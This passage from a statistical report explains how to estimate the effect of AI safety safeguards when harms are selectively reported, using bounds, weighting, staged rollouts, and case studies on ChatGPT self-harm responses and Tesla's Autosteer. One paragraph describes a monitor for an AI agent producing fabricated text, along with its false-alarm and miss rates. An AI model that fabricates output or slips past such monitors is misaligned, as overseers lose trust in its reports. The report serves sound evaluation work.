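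Assigning individual patients would have avoided that loss, but the measured effect would probably have been too small. In the earlier study, the share of visits that initially triggered a serious alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, which suggests that they had learned from it. Clinicians who used it for only half their patients would have applied those lessons to the other half too. For the same reason, a company should assign whole families or workplaces if users are likely to share what they learn from a warning.

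### Rolling out a safeguard in stages

Many companies introduce controls gradually anyway. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a system for controlling a company's AI traffic that runs new limits in shadow mode, blocking nothing, until their effect is understood. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026) recommends starting with replays of old cases, then moving to shadow mode, low-risk tasks and finally a randomised or stepped-wedge comparison.

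*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports a staged test of a monitor that checks a working AI agent for signs of fabricated text. On its first live run in shadow mode, the monitor wrongly flagged repeated star ratings as fabrication. The developers corrected the rule, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without an alert. This is useful evidence about false alarms, although they could still occur on up to 11% of days. It is little evidence about missed failures, because there may have been no failures to detect. In an earlier offline test, the monitor caught all six failures, but a sample that small is compatible with a miss rate of more than a third.

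In a stepped-wedge rollout, every group eventually gets the safeguard, in random order. Suppose the assistant has 250 dangerous conversations a month in each of four regions, and a separate model update reduces the risk of harm by a fifth from month 3. The table shows the number of harms, in bold where the safeguard is on.

| Region | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
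| A | 100 | **25** | **20** | **20** | **20** |
| B | 100 | 100 | **20** | **20** | **20** |
| C | 100 | 100 | 80 | **20** | **20** |
| D | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 | **20** |

Harms fall by 80% from month 1 to month 5, but that includes the effect of the update. Comparing regions within month 3 gives 40 harms against 160, which is the correct reduction of 75%. With only four regions, an unlucky order could still make the result misleading, so a company should use many small groups if it can.

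A company that introduces a safeguard to some customers before others has to choose the order at random. If it starts with its safest customers, it will find little harm among them whether or not the safeguard works.

### The objection to withholding a safeguard

A company that believes its safeguard prevents injuries may object to leaving anyone without it. The objection is serious, because in the example above, turning the safeguard on everywhere in month 2 would have prevented another 405 harms.

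If the company can't reach everyone at once, because it has too few reviewers or has to translate the warning, some users must wait anyway. If the company chooses the order by lottery, it withholds nothing it could have provided, and a lottery is arguably fairer than serving the largest customers first. This justification doesn't apply if the safeguard is ready for everyone and the company delays it only for the study.

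Another option is to give everyone a safeguard and compare two versions, such as a warning alone and a warning with an offer to talk to a person. No user goes without a safeguard, but the trial measures only the difference between the versions, so it can't show whether two versions with similar results both work or both fail.

A short trial may also be easier to defend than a long one. If the safeguard really cuts the risk from 40% to 10%, a trial with 40 dangerous conversations in each group has about a 90% chance of detecting the effect. Enrolment would take less than three days, and the safeguard would have prevented about 12 of the harms in the group without it. If the safeguard cuts the risk only to 35%, each group would need about 2,000 conversations for the same chance, and enrolment would take about four months. The company doesn't know in advance how large the effect is, so an independent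 committee should monitor the results and stop the trial if the answer becomes clear early.

The objection is weaker when the existing evidence for a safeguard is weak. If the safeguard might do nothing, or might drive users to a less safe product, the people without it are not clearly worse off.

### Who can see the conversations

Most of these methods require access to ordinary use, and for AI systems the developer usually controls that access. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) argue that regulators know far less about the risks than the companies do. They propose a government system for reporting harmful events, in which reporting would at first be mandatory only for narrowly defined, severe events. Such a system would reveal problems that regulators now miss, but it would rely on someone to report them and would not supply a denominator.

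*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers keep activity logs and give them to investigators on request. These logs can help explain why an agent failed, but better records of each incident would not provide a comparison group. To estimate how often agents fail, investigators also need logs from a random sample of occasions when nobody reported a problem.

Outsiders can collect some data without the developer. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension that flagged worrying replies, and followed them for two weeks. Nearly all became more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour did not necessarily change in discernible ways.

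The method gives researchers a known but small number of conversations. If each of the 45 users had five conversations a day, the study would cover 3,150 conversations, and about three of them would be dangerous at the assistant's rate. The participants also volunteered and could pause the tool, possibly when a conversation became most private.

Privacy limits the developer's own audits too. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a stranger, and an audit may have a stranger read them. Asking for consent protects users but can reintroduce selection bias. In Korom and colleagues' study, patients had agreed to the use of their data in 77.7% of eligible visits, and only about 38% of patients answered the follow-up call. If people who do badly are less likely to consent or answer, the audit will undercount harm.

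A reasonable compromise is for independent auditors to work inside the company. They would choose the random sample themselves, read the conversations with names removed, and take only counts out of the company. They should also report how many conversations the company excluded and why, because the sample represents only the conversations it was drawn from.

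## Correcting or bounding an estimate made from reported cases

An evaluator outside the company may have no audit, comparison group or access to the logs. They can still make an estimate from the reports if they know something about who reports. Otherwise, they can only narrow the answer to a range, which is often wide.

### When the odds ratio among reports is right

In the running example, users report half of the harmful conversations and 1% of the harmless ones, whether the safeguard is on or off.

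| | Safeguard on | Safeguard off | On ÷ off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of harmful conversations | 50 | 200 | |
| Reports of harmless conversations | 9 | 6 | |
| Harmful share of reports | 85% | 97% | 0.87 |
| Odds of harm among reports | 5.6 | 33.3 | **0.17** |
| Odds of harm among all dangerous conversations | 0.11 | 0.67 | **0.17** |

The harmful share of reports barely changes, but the odds ratio is correct, because (50 ÷ 9) ÷ (200 ÷ 6) equals (100 ÷ 900) ÷ (400 ÷ 600). Selective reporting multiplies the odds of harm by 50 in both columns, and the 50 cancels when we divide one column's odds by the other's. It doesn't cancel when we compare shares, because the denominator of each share includes the harmful reports.

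Didelez, Kreiner and Keiding (2010), in *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling*, work out when an evaluator can rely on the odds ratio. For the assistant, it is reliable if reporting depends on the harm or the safeguard, but not both. The evaluator has to hold constant anything else that affects reporting. For example, if paying users complain more and are also more likely to have the safeguard, the evaluator has to make the comparison separately for paying users and other users.

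The estimate is imprecise because only 15 of the 265 reports describe harmless conversations. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.06 to 0.49. An evaluator whose files contain only harmful cases can't calculate an odds ratio.

Converting the odds ratio into a risk ratio also requires the risk without the safeguard:

risk ratio = odds ratio ÷ (1 − risk without the fix + risk without the fix × odds ratio)

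With the true risk of 40%, this gives 0.25. If the evaluator did not know that risk, an odds ratio of one sixth could mean that the safeguard prevents 82% of harm (if the risk without it is 10%) or only 50% (if it is 80%).

### The selection formula

When the safeguard does affect reporting, the evaluator can correct the odds ratio with the formula given earlier for complaints, written out here with all four reporting probabilities:

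observed odds ratio = true odds ratio × (s₁₁ × s₀₀) ÷ (s₁₀ × s₀₁)

The first index marks the safeguard (1 for on, 0 for off) and the second marks harm (1 for harm, 0 for none), so s₁₀ is the probability that someone reports a harmless conversation with the safeguard on.

In the earlier example of a warning with a link to the complaint form, users reported 80% of harmful conversations with the safeguard on instead of 50%. If the same happens with a safeguard that works, reviewers receive 80 reports of harmful conversations instead of 50, and the observed odds ratio rises to (80 ÷ 9) ÷ (200 ÷ 6) = 0.27. The correction factor is (0.80 × 0.01) ÷ (0.01 × 0.50) = 1.6, and dividing 0.27 by 1.6 gives the true value of 0.17.

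A small difference in selection can matter a lot in a real trial. *Applying quantitative bias analysis to estimate the plausible effects of selection bias* re-examines a trial of screening for people with osteoarthritis. After six months, 159 of 374 patients in the screening group had high pain, compared with 236 of 680 in the control group. With an odds ratio of 1.39, screening seemed to make pain worse. But the trial had recruited and kept only 12.3% of eligible patients in the screening group and 16.0% in the control group.

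That gap causes no bias if, within each group, patients with high and low pain were equally likely to take part. Suppose instead that 16.0% of high-pain patients took part in each group, and that the screening group's lower participation was entirely among low-pain patients. The corrected odds ratio from the published counts would then be about 0.91, which would make screening look slightly helpful.

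### Weighting each report

Inverse-probability weighting uses the same probabilities to estimate the risks themselves. It works like the weighting in the stratified audit, except that each report counts as 1 ÷ its reporting probability.

| | Reports | Reporting probability | Weight | Estimated conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard on, harm | 50 | 50% | 2 | 100 |
| Safeguard on, no harm | 9 | 1% | 100 | 900 |
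| Safeguard off, harm | 200 | 50% | 2 | 400 |
| Safeguard off, no harm | 6 | 1% | 100 | 600 |

The estimated risks of 10% and 40% are correct, but they are sensitive to the assumed reporting rate and to chance. An evaluator who believed that users report 2% of harmless conversations would estimate risks of 18% and 57%, and a reduction of 68% instead of 75%. Nine reports could also easily have been five or fifteen by chance, and each is given a weight of 100. If the evaluator knows from another source that there were 1,000 dangerous conversations, weighting only the harmful reports and dividing by 1,000 is better.

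Kinds of harm that people report at different rates need different weights. In an earlier example, users reported 80% of sudden harms and 20% of slow ones, and two fixes that each prevented 75% of harm seemed to prevent 60% and 90%. Weighting each reported sudden harm by 1.25 and each reported slow one by 5 gives the correct 75% for both.

The best source for the reporting probabilities is an audit that finds harms independently of user reports. In the earlier capture–recapture example, users had reported 20 of the 40 harms that the audit found, so the estimated probability is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 66%. The 50 reports with the safeguard on could then represent about 75 to 150 harms, and the range would be wider if it also allowed for chance variation in the number of reports.

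Without an audit, the evaluator may still be able to rule out some probabilities. *Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias* suggests using outside facts such as response rates, population averages and negative controls, which are outcomes the intervention can't affect. For instance, if 40% of dangerous conversations come from paying users but the weighted reports imply 70%, the assumed probabilities are wrong. They are also wrong if the weighted reports suggest that the safeguard prevents lost chat histories, which it can't affect.

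### How far the assumptions can move

Sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with a range of plausible reporting probabilities. The next table shows the estimated change in harm from the same 50 and 200 harmful reports, assuming 1,000 dangerous conversations in each month. The columns give the share of harmful conversations that users report with the safeguard on, and the rows give the share with it off.

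| Reported with safeguard off | 80% with it on | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −92% | −88% | −75% | −50% | −38% |
| 50% | −84% | −75% | −50% | 0% | +25% |
| 80% | −75% | −60% | −20% | +60% | +100% |

The conclusion reverses if harmed users are less than a quarter as likely to report with the safeguard on as with it off. The evaluator can then ask whether anything could have reduced reporting that much. Hiding the complaint form could, as in the first section's example. Embarrassment about having ignored a warning would have to stop more than three in four of the users who would otherwise have complained from complaining, which seems unlikely but possible.

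A graph can cover more combinations than a table. *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* (Chung and Lin, 2023) develops one for health surveys and applies it to data from 15,247 people in Taiwan, 87.74% of whom had agreed to let researchers link their insurance records.

It can be easier to guess the outcomes of unseen cases than the probability of seeing them. *Quantifying selection bias due to unobserved patients in pharmacoepidemiologic studies* (Bokern, Rentsch and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a study that compared two kinds of inhaler, one containing a steroid, in people with chronic lung disease who were in English hospitals with COVID-19. Of these patients, 42 of 107 steroid users and 50 of 133 others died, an odds ratio of 1.07. Some people who were just as ill never reached hospital. Death records showed that 20 steroid users and 22 others among them had died of COVID-19,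 but nobody knew how many had recovered at home.

Bokern and colleagues therefore assumed various odds of death outside hospital and worked out the number of recoveries from the known deaths.

| Assumed odds of death outside hospital, compared with inside | Corrected odds ratio |
|---|---|
| The same for both groups | 1.07 |
| Doubled for steroid users only | 1.28 |
| Halved for steroid users only | 0.81 |
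| Doubled for both groups | 1.08 |

They conclude that plausible differences in selection were unlikely to have changed the study's findings. That is fair, but the original confidence interval, 0.63 to 1.81, was already too wide to show whether the steroid helped or harmed, and none of the corrections changed that. The point estimate, however, ranged from a 28% increase in the odds of death to a 19% decrease.

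Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, prefer to start with assumptions that almost everyone would accept and report the whole range of answers consistent with them. They object to the usual sensitivity analysis, in which a researcher tries several strong assumptions and gets a precise answer from each, because often none of those assumptions is realistic.

### Worst-case bounds

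The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, known as partial identification, over several decades. It begins by assuming nothing about the unreported cases. With the safeguard on, users report 59 of the 1,000 dangerous conversations. The other 941 could all have ended without harm or all in harm, so the number of harms is between 50 and 991. With the safeguard off, 794 conversations are unreported, so the number of harms is between 200 and 994.

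| | Lowest possible risk | Highest possible risk | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard on | 5% | 99.1% | 94.1 points |
| Safeguard off | 20% | 99.4% | 79.4 points |

The width of each range is the share of conversations that nobody reported, so more reports narrow it only if they cover a larger share of the total. The safeguard could have prevented 95% of harm or caused a nearly fivefold increase, so the data alone do not show whether it reduced or increased harm.

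Worst-case bounds are often this wide. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician Cochran tried them on surveys in 1953 and gave them up because they were so wide. The method becomes useful when assumptions are added to narrow the range. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each assumption narrows it, so that readers can see which ones a conclusion depends on. The table below applies each assumption separately.

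| Assumption | Risk with safeguard | Risk without it | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% to 99% | 20% to 99% | 0.05 to 4.96 |
| Harm is no more common in unreported conversations than in reported ones | 5% to 85% | 20% to 97% | 0.05 to 4.24 |
| Users report at least a quarter of harmful conversations | 5% to 20% | 20% to 80% | 0.06 to 1.00 |
| The safeguard at most halves a harmed user's chance of reporting | 5% to 50% | 20% to 99% | 0.05 to 0.50 |
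| The safeguard does not lower that chance | 5% to 25% | 20% to 99% | 0.05 to 0.25 |

Because nearly all the reports describe harm, the assumption about unreported conversations is almost certainly true but barely narrows the estimate. Assuming that users report at least a quarter of harmful conversations is just enough to rule out an increase in harm. That assumption would be risky without an audit, since incident reports at the American hospitals in the 2012 study captured only 14% of harm.

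The last assumption, that harmed users are at least as likely to report with the safeguard on, tightens the bound far more. Under it, a fall from 200 reports to 50 means that harm fell by at least 75%, however many users stay silent. The assumption is defensible when the safeguard's warning comes with a link to the complaint form. If the evaluator suspects that warnings make people too embarrassed to report, a weaker assumption, that the chance of reporting falls by no more than half, still implies that harm fell by at least 50%.

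The assumption that helped so little here was much more useful to Manski and Molinari in bounding the COVID-19 infection rate in Illinois. By 6 April 2020, the state had tested about 0.5% of its people, so without any assumption about the rest, the rate could have been almost anything. Most people needed symptoms or contact with a known case to get a test, so it was reasonable to assume that infection was no more common among untested people than among tested ones. Together with assumptions about the accuracy of the tests, this put the rate between 0.1% and 51.7%.

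That range is still very wide, but similar bounds for Italy showed that the death rate among confirmed cases overstated the danger of an infection. Of the confirmed cases there, 12.5% had died, whereas Manski and Molinari calculated that at most 8.6% of all infected people had died.

A range from 0.05 to 4.96 is little help to a company that has to decide whether to keep a safeguard. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that a precise answer based on an unsupported assumption offers only "incredible certitude", and that people can make reasonable choices without pretending to know more than they do. One common rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. Keeping a harmful safeguard could raise the risk by up to 79 percentage points (from 20% to 99.1%), while removing a good one could raise it by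 up to 94 (from 5% to 99.4%). Under this rule, the company should keep the safeguard if it has no other drawbacks. The company could not cite that choice as evidence that the safeguard works, because the rule is a way to choose without knowing whether it does.

### Smith and VanderWeele's bounds

Sometimes an evaluator suspects that a particular hidden factor has distorted the data. Smith and VanderWeele (2019), in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, show how to calculate the largest error such a factor could cause. Their method needs two numbers for each of the groups being compared. One, *a*, is how many times higher the risk of harm is at the worst level of the factor than at the best. The other, *b*, is how many times more common some level of the factor is among people in the data than among those left out, or the reverse in the comparison group. The largest possible error is

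bounding factor = (*a*₁ × *b*₁) ÷ (*a*₁ + *b*₁ − 1) × (*a*₀ × *b*₀) ÷ (*a*₀ + *b*₀ − 1)

Suppose the company phones everyone who had a dangerous conversation, and 60% answer in each group. Among those who answer, 40% came to harm without the safeguard and 16% with it, a risk ratio of 2.5 for having no safeguard. The evaluator worries that severe distress raises the risk of harm and also affects whether users answer. If distress doubles the risk of harm and is up to 1.5 times as common among users who answer as among those who don't, or the reverse, each half of the formula is (2 × 1.5) ÷ (2 + 1.5 − 1) = 1.2, and the bounding factor is 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. The true ratio is then at least 2.5 ÷ 1.44 = 1.74, so the safeguard prevents at least 42% of harm, compared with the 60% estimated from users who answered.

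Smith and VanderWeele apply the method to a Brazilian study of the Zika virus and microcephaly, a condition in which babies are born with unusually small heads. The study found an odds ratio of 73.1, but it left out pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion. Women's access to medical care could have affected both whether a pregnancy ended that way and the risk of microcephaly. With fairly large values assumed for these effects, the bounding factor is 1.51, which lowers the odds ratio only to 48.4.

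An evaluator who can't put numbers on the hidden factor can instead calculate how strong it would have to be to explain the whole result. If all four numbers are equal, each must be at least

√RR + √(RR − √RR)

where RR is the observed risk ratio. This gives 16.6 for the Zika study, which is implausibly large for a difference in access to care. For the phone survey it gives only 2.5, and a factor that strong is easier to imagine.

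The method can also support a suspicion of bias. Smith and VanderWeele apply it to the dispute over oestrogen and cancer of the womb lining, where the odds ratio was 11.98 in the conventional comparison and 2.30 among women who had all had diagnostic procedures. Selection could explain the gap only if, among women not taking oestrogen, cancer was more than 5.2 times as common in those who had a procedure as in those who did not. That seems quite possible, since doctors perform these procedures when they suspect something is wrong.

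These bounds are a poor fit for complaints, however. They assume that, among users with the same hidden factor and the same safeguard status, those who were harmed are as likely to appear in the data as those who weren't. Users often complain because they were harmed, so the hidden factor would have to include the harm itself or its visible effects. The value of *a* could then be so large that the bound would be useless. Smith and VanderWeele set aside the case in which harm alone affects selection, because the odds ratio is already correct there.

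Zetterstrom, Sjölander and Waernbaum (2025), in *Investigations of sharp bounds for causal effects under selection bias*, also call the requirement strong for many real applications. They show that the bounds are often wider than necessary and derive tighter ones using the share of people who end up in the data. In the phone survey, knowing that 60% answered raises the guaranteed reduction from 42% to 54%. *SelectionBias* (2023) describes free software that calculates several such bounds, and *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* (2020) extends the method to data that also contain misclassified outcomes, such as unverified complaints.

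Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose applying Manski's bounds and a related measure, the E-value, to AI incident databases, but they don't calculate either for a real database. Manski's bounds need the number of unreported cases, which these databases can't provide, and if the reported share is tiny, the bounds will be too wide to be much use. The E-value they describe measures how strong an unmeasured confounder (a factor that affects both who gets the safeguard and who comes to harm) would have to be to explain away a result. For a risk ratio of 4, the E-value is 7.5, while Smith and VanderWeele's general measure for selection bias is 3.4. Using the E-value for selection bias without checking the extra assumptions this requires could therefore make a result look much more robust than it is.

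### Cases that nobody could report

No correction can recover a kind of case that has no chance of being reported. Its weight would be 1 ÷ 0, and there would be no reports to apply it to. For example, suppose the assistant also causes 300 slow harms a month that users never connect with it, and the safeguard does nothing about them. Total harms fall from 700 to 400 a month, a 43% reduction. Reports still fall from 200 to 50, and an evaluator who weighted them correctly would estimate a 75% reduction.

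The odds ratio fails too, because the safeguard changes the mix of harms, which lowers the average probability that a harm is reported from 29% to 12.5%. A sensitivity analysis could include that change, but the reports would give the evaluator no reason to consider it.

The evaluator cannot tell from the reports whether a missing kind of case is impossible to report or just unlikely to be reported. If 500 such cases occur and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being reported, there is a 61% chance that none will be. Worst-case bounds remain valid if the missing cases are part of the known exposure. If the company's definition of a dangerous conversation leaves them out, the bounds don't cover them, and the evaluator can only limit the claim to the kinds of harm that people are able to report.

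## Checking published claims that a safeguard worked

Readers of a published claim rarely have the data behind it, but the publication often gives enough detail to work out where the cases came from and which assumption produced the result. The claims below concern chatbots and self-harm, Tesla's steering software, and self-driving cars.

### OpenAI's figures on self-harm

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.3 million people a week, based on about 850 million weekly users, the figure Mengesha and colleagues use for December 2025.

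OpenAI measured the effect of the update in three ways. An automated grader compared the new model with the August version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about each subject. OpenAI also estimated the change in real conversations. Clinicians compared how the new model and GPT-4o, an older model, responded in difficult conversations.

| | Self-harm and suicide | Psychosis, mania and similar | Emotional reliance on AI |
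|---|---|---|---|
| Failures on the automated test, August model | 23% | 73% | 50% |
| Failures on the automated test, October model | 9% | 8% | 3% |
| **Reduction on the automated test** | **61%** | **89%** | **94%** |
| **Estimated reduction in real conversations** | **65%** | **65%** | **About 80%** |
| **Reduction that clinicians found, compared with GPT-4o** | **52%** | **39%** | **42%** |

For self-harm, the automated test and the estimate from real conversations show nearly the same improvement. For the other two subjects, the test shows a larger improvement. One likely reason is that the test cases concentrate on the old model's weak points. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers a related set of tests, explains that the company built those tests around cases its existing models handled badly. OpenAI warns in both documents that error rates on these tests do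 not represent average use.

The 65% figure for real conversations is the most relevant, but it is hard to check. OpenAI doesn't give the failure rates before and after the update or the number of conversations it examined. The self-harm figure also includes the effect of other safeguards OpenAI introduced around the same time. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block content because a classifier rated it as less serious than it was. If a similar classifier selects the conversations for the estimate, some of the worst ones will be missing.

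The clinicians' figures do not depend on a classifier's judgement, although pairs of clinicians agreed on only 71–77% of answers. All three methods measure the quality of ChatGPT's answers, not how many users came to harm.

### Lawsuits and incident databases

In several lawsuits, families allege that a chatbot without adequate safeguards contributed to a relative's suicide. These cases are a highly selected sample. Someone has to have died or suffered badly, the family has to find the messages and connect them with the harm, and a lawyer has to think the case is worth bringing. A person whom a chatbot persuaded to call a helpline has no reason to sue. Lawsuits therefore cannot show how often chatbots do harm, or whether they prevent more deaths than they contribute to.

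Lawsuits are an even poorer guide to whether the October update worked. A suit filed in 2026 may concern conversations from 2024 with a model the company has since replaced, so suits could keep increasing for years after a successful fix. A decrease would be ambiguous too, because settlements can discourage new suits or encourage them, and they may keep evidence out of court. In January 2026, for example, Google and the companion chatbot maker Character.AI agreed to settle suits over teenagers' suicides and mental health.

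Individual cases can still reveal what a test misses. Jiao and colleagues describe a 14-year-old who talked to a Character.AI persona for months before he died by suicide. They point out that such a relationship can end in harm without any single reply crossing a safety threshold. A test that grades one reply at a time could therefore pass every reply.

The incident databases contain few such cases. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2025, but only six describe individual people. Three report safety tests in which researchers provoked bad answers, and three are general accounts of the problem.

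Mengesha and colleagues also used a language model to estimate how many harms each entry represents. The estimated total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase comes from two of the general accounts, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. A company can therefore increase the recorded harm by a factor of thousands by publishing such a statistic.

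Mengesha and colleagues' software is meant to report no trend when either year has fewer than three full matches. This comparison should therefore not have produced one, because 2024 had only two. They do call the counts individually unrepresentative, and they base their main estimate on other data.

### An estimate built on difficult conversations

The estimate reported in the first section starts with the number of people who use chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues use ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic and the share of its users who are American to calculate that weekly US users of all chatbots grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They assume that 0.15% of these users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm each week, which gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

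Multiplying the number of conversations each month by the failure rates given earlier (60% until July 2025, then 20%, then 8% from October) gives 2.4 million undesired responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

harm per conversation in 2024 = 2.4 ÷ 4 = 0.60

harm per conversation in 2025 = 4 ÷ 12 = 0.33

ratio = 0.33 ÷ 0.60 = 0.56

(The paper inverts the fraction in this step, writing 3/1.7 = 0.55, but the answer is about right.) Because exposure rose and harm per conversation fell, the paper classifies the trend as "Mitigating", a category that, according to the paper, suggests existing safeguards are working.

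The 0.15% and the assumed American share of users do not affect the ratio, because each appears in both the harm and the exposure and cancels. That leaves the average of the assumed failure rates, weighted by each month's use. The "Mitigating" result therefore depends almost entirely on those rates, which come from conversations that OpenAI chose because models tend to fail on them.

If ordinary conversations fail less often, the totals are too high. The trend may also be wrong, depending on how failures in ordinary conversations changed. The table compares several possibilities, using a rough reconstruction of the monthly figures for 2025: 5.2 million conversations before August, 2.4 million in August and September, and 4.4 million from October.

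| Assumption | Undesired responses in 2024 | In 2025 | Harm per conversation, compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations fail at the assumed rates | 2.4 million | 4.0 million | 0.56 |
| All fail at a tenth of those rates | 240,000 | 400,000 | 0.56 |
| One in ten fails at those rates, and 2% of the rest fail under every model | 310,000 | 620,000 | 0.66 |
| One in ten fails at those rates, and 5% of the rest fail under every model | 420,000 | 940,000 | 0.75 |

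In the second row, the failure rates are off by the same proportion in both years, so the error cancels, as a stable bias should. In the last two rows, the updates help only with difficult conversations, and the improvement shrinks from 44% to 34% or 25%.

The direction of the trend is more certain than its size. Suppose again that one conversation in ten is difficult, and that the old model failed in 1% of the others. Harm per conversation would have risen only if the newer models failed in more than 6% of the other conversations. This seems unlikely, given that OpenAI estimates a large improvement in real use.

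The assumed 60% failure rate for GPT-4o is a more serious weakness. The assumed 20% and 8% are close to the 23% and 9% on OpenAI's automated test, but the text of OpenAI's announcement gives no failure rate for GPT-4o. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that some of OpenAI's results appear only as graphs or relative changes. The announcement compares GPT-4o with the October model on self-harm only once, reporting a 52% reduction based on clinicians' ratings. A fall from 60% to 8% is an 87% reduction. If the October model failed 52% less often than GPT-4o, and nothing improved before October, harm per conversation in 2025 would be 0.81 times its earlier level, and there would have been about 5.8 million undesired responses instead of 4 million.

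Mengesha and colleagues allow for uncertainty in their model by drawing many random values for the four totals and classifying each draw. Most harm figures fall between half and double the estimate, and most exposure figures fall within a factor of 1.5 of it. "Mitigating" receives a weight of 58.6%, "Unclassifiable" 31.6% and "Escalating" 9.8%.

The 58.6% is easy to misread as the probability that harm per conversation fell. A recalculation from the published inputs shows that it fell in about 82% of draws, rose in about 14%, and stayed flat (changed by less than about 5%) in the rest. The model subtracts the 14% from the 82%, divides the remaining 68% or so between "Mitigating" and "Escalating", and assigns everything else to "Unclassifiable". This procedure is cautious, but if the ratio were 0.81, it would give "Mitigating" only about 18% and "Unclassifiable" about 72%.

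ChatGPT's answers to people in danger probably improved in 2025, but the number of bad answers may well have grown because many more people used chatbots. The evidence doesn't support a precise figure for either. A random sample of relevant conversations from before and after each update, graded by clinicians who didn't know which model had answered, would be much better evidence than another year of lawsuits or database entries.

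### Tesla's 40% lower crash rate

In May 2016 a Tesla driver died in Florida when his car, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, hit a lorry crossing the road. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated and found no defect. In its January 2017 report, NHTSA also stated that the rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed had dropped by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. Elon Musk tweeted the finding, and Fortune (2017) presented it as support for his claim that Autopilot prevented accidents.

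Tesla cited the figure again after another driver died in March 2018, and this time NHTSA objected. According to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2018), the agency called its calculation a "cursory comparison" that "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology". NHTSA had made the comparison to see whether cars with Autosteer crashed more often, which would have justified further investigation. The comparison also counted all miles driven after Autosteer was installed, whether or not the driver was using it.

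The data became public only after Quality Control Systems, a small data-analysis company in Maryland, sued for them. Its report *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) found that for most of the 43,781 cars, the exact mileage before Autosteer was installed was unknown.

| What the data contain | Cars | Airbag crashes before | Million miles before | Airbag crashes after | Million miles after |
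|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| No mileage near installation, so NHTSA assumed Autosteer was there from the start | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| One reading before installation and one after, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| A reading after installation but none before | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| **All cars, including 135 others** | **43,781** | **86** | **64.8** | **192** | **235.9** |

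The bottom row gives NHTSA's result. There were 1.33 airbag crashes per million miles before Autosteer and 0.81 after, a drop of 39%. But 18 of the 86 earlier crashes involved cars with no recorded miles before installation. These crashes raise the earlier rate without adding miles to its denominator. Without them, the drop is 22%.

The gaps between readings cause a similar error. If a car's last reading before Autosteer was installed was 1,000 miles, the next was 9,000 and the final one was 20,000, NHTSA's method counts 1,000 miles before installation and 11,000 after, and ignores the 8,000 in between. Across the 8,881 cars with such gaps, the ignored distance was 2.6 times the distance counted before installation. The crash rate in this group rose by about 61% if all of the ignored distance was driven before installation, and fell by about 77% if all of it was driven after.

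Among the 5,714 cars with exact mileage, the crash rate rose from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles, an increase of 59%. This figure is not a sound replacement for the 40% reduction, because the group is only 13% of the cars and nobody has explained why their records were complete when others were not. The two rates are based on 32 and 64 crashes, so the 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 4% to 143%, even before allowing for bias.

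Leaving out wrecked cars may also explain much of the increase. A car entered the data only if it eventually received Autopilot, so a car destroyed in a crash before then would be missing. Of the 86 cars in airbag crashes before Autosteer was installed, 83 returned to the road and were driven with it. Quality Control Systems calls this remarkable, and it suggests that wrecked cars are missing. Adding about 19 missing crashes among cars otherwise like the 5,714 would remove the whole increase.

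Other errors make Autosteer look better than it is. Some of the earlier miles were driven before Tesla switched on automatic emergency braking and collision warnings, so these features could account for part of any later improvement. NHTSA could have allowed for this by asking for data on Teslas of the same age without Autopilot. Quality Control Systems had criticised NHTSA before, but it says it has no financial interest in Tesla or its competitors. It also warns that it cannot judge how trustworthy the data are.

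In a reply quoted in Autocar's *Tesla Autosteer ability to reduce accidents challenged by report*, Tesla objected that the reanalysis had dismissed all but 5,714 cars and covered about 0.5% of the miles that Teslas had driven by then. The first objection is a good reason to doubt the 59% increase, but it doesn't support the 40% reduction, which depends on the missing miles. The second is irrelevant because NHTSA's calculation didn't include the later miles either. NHTSA said only that it was reviewing the report and would comment as appropriate.

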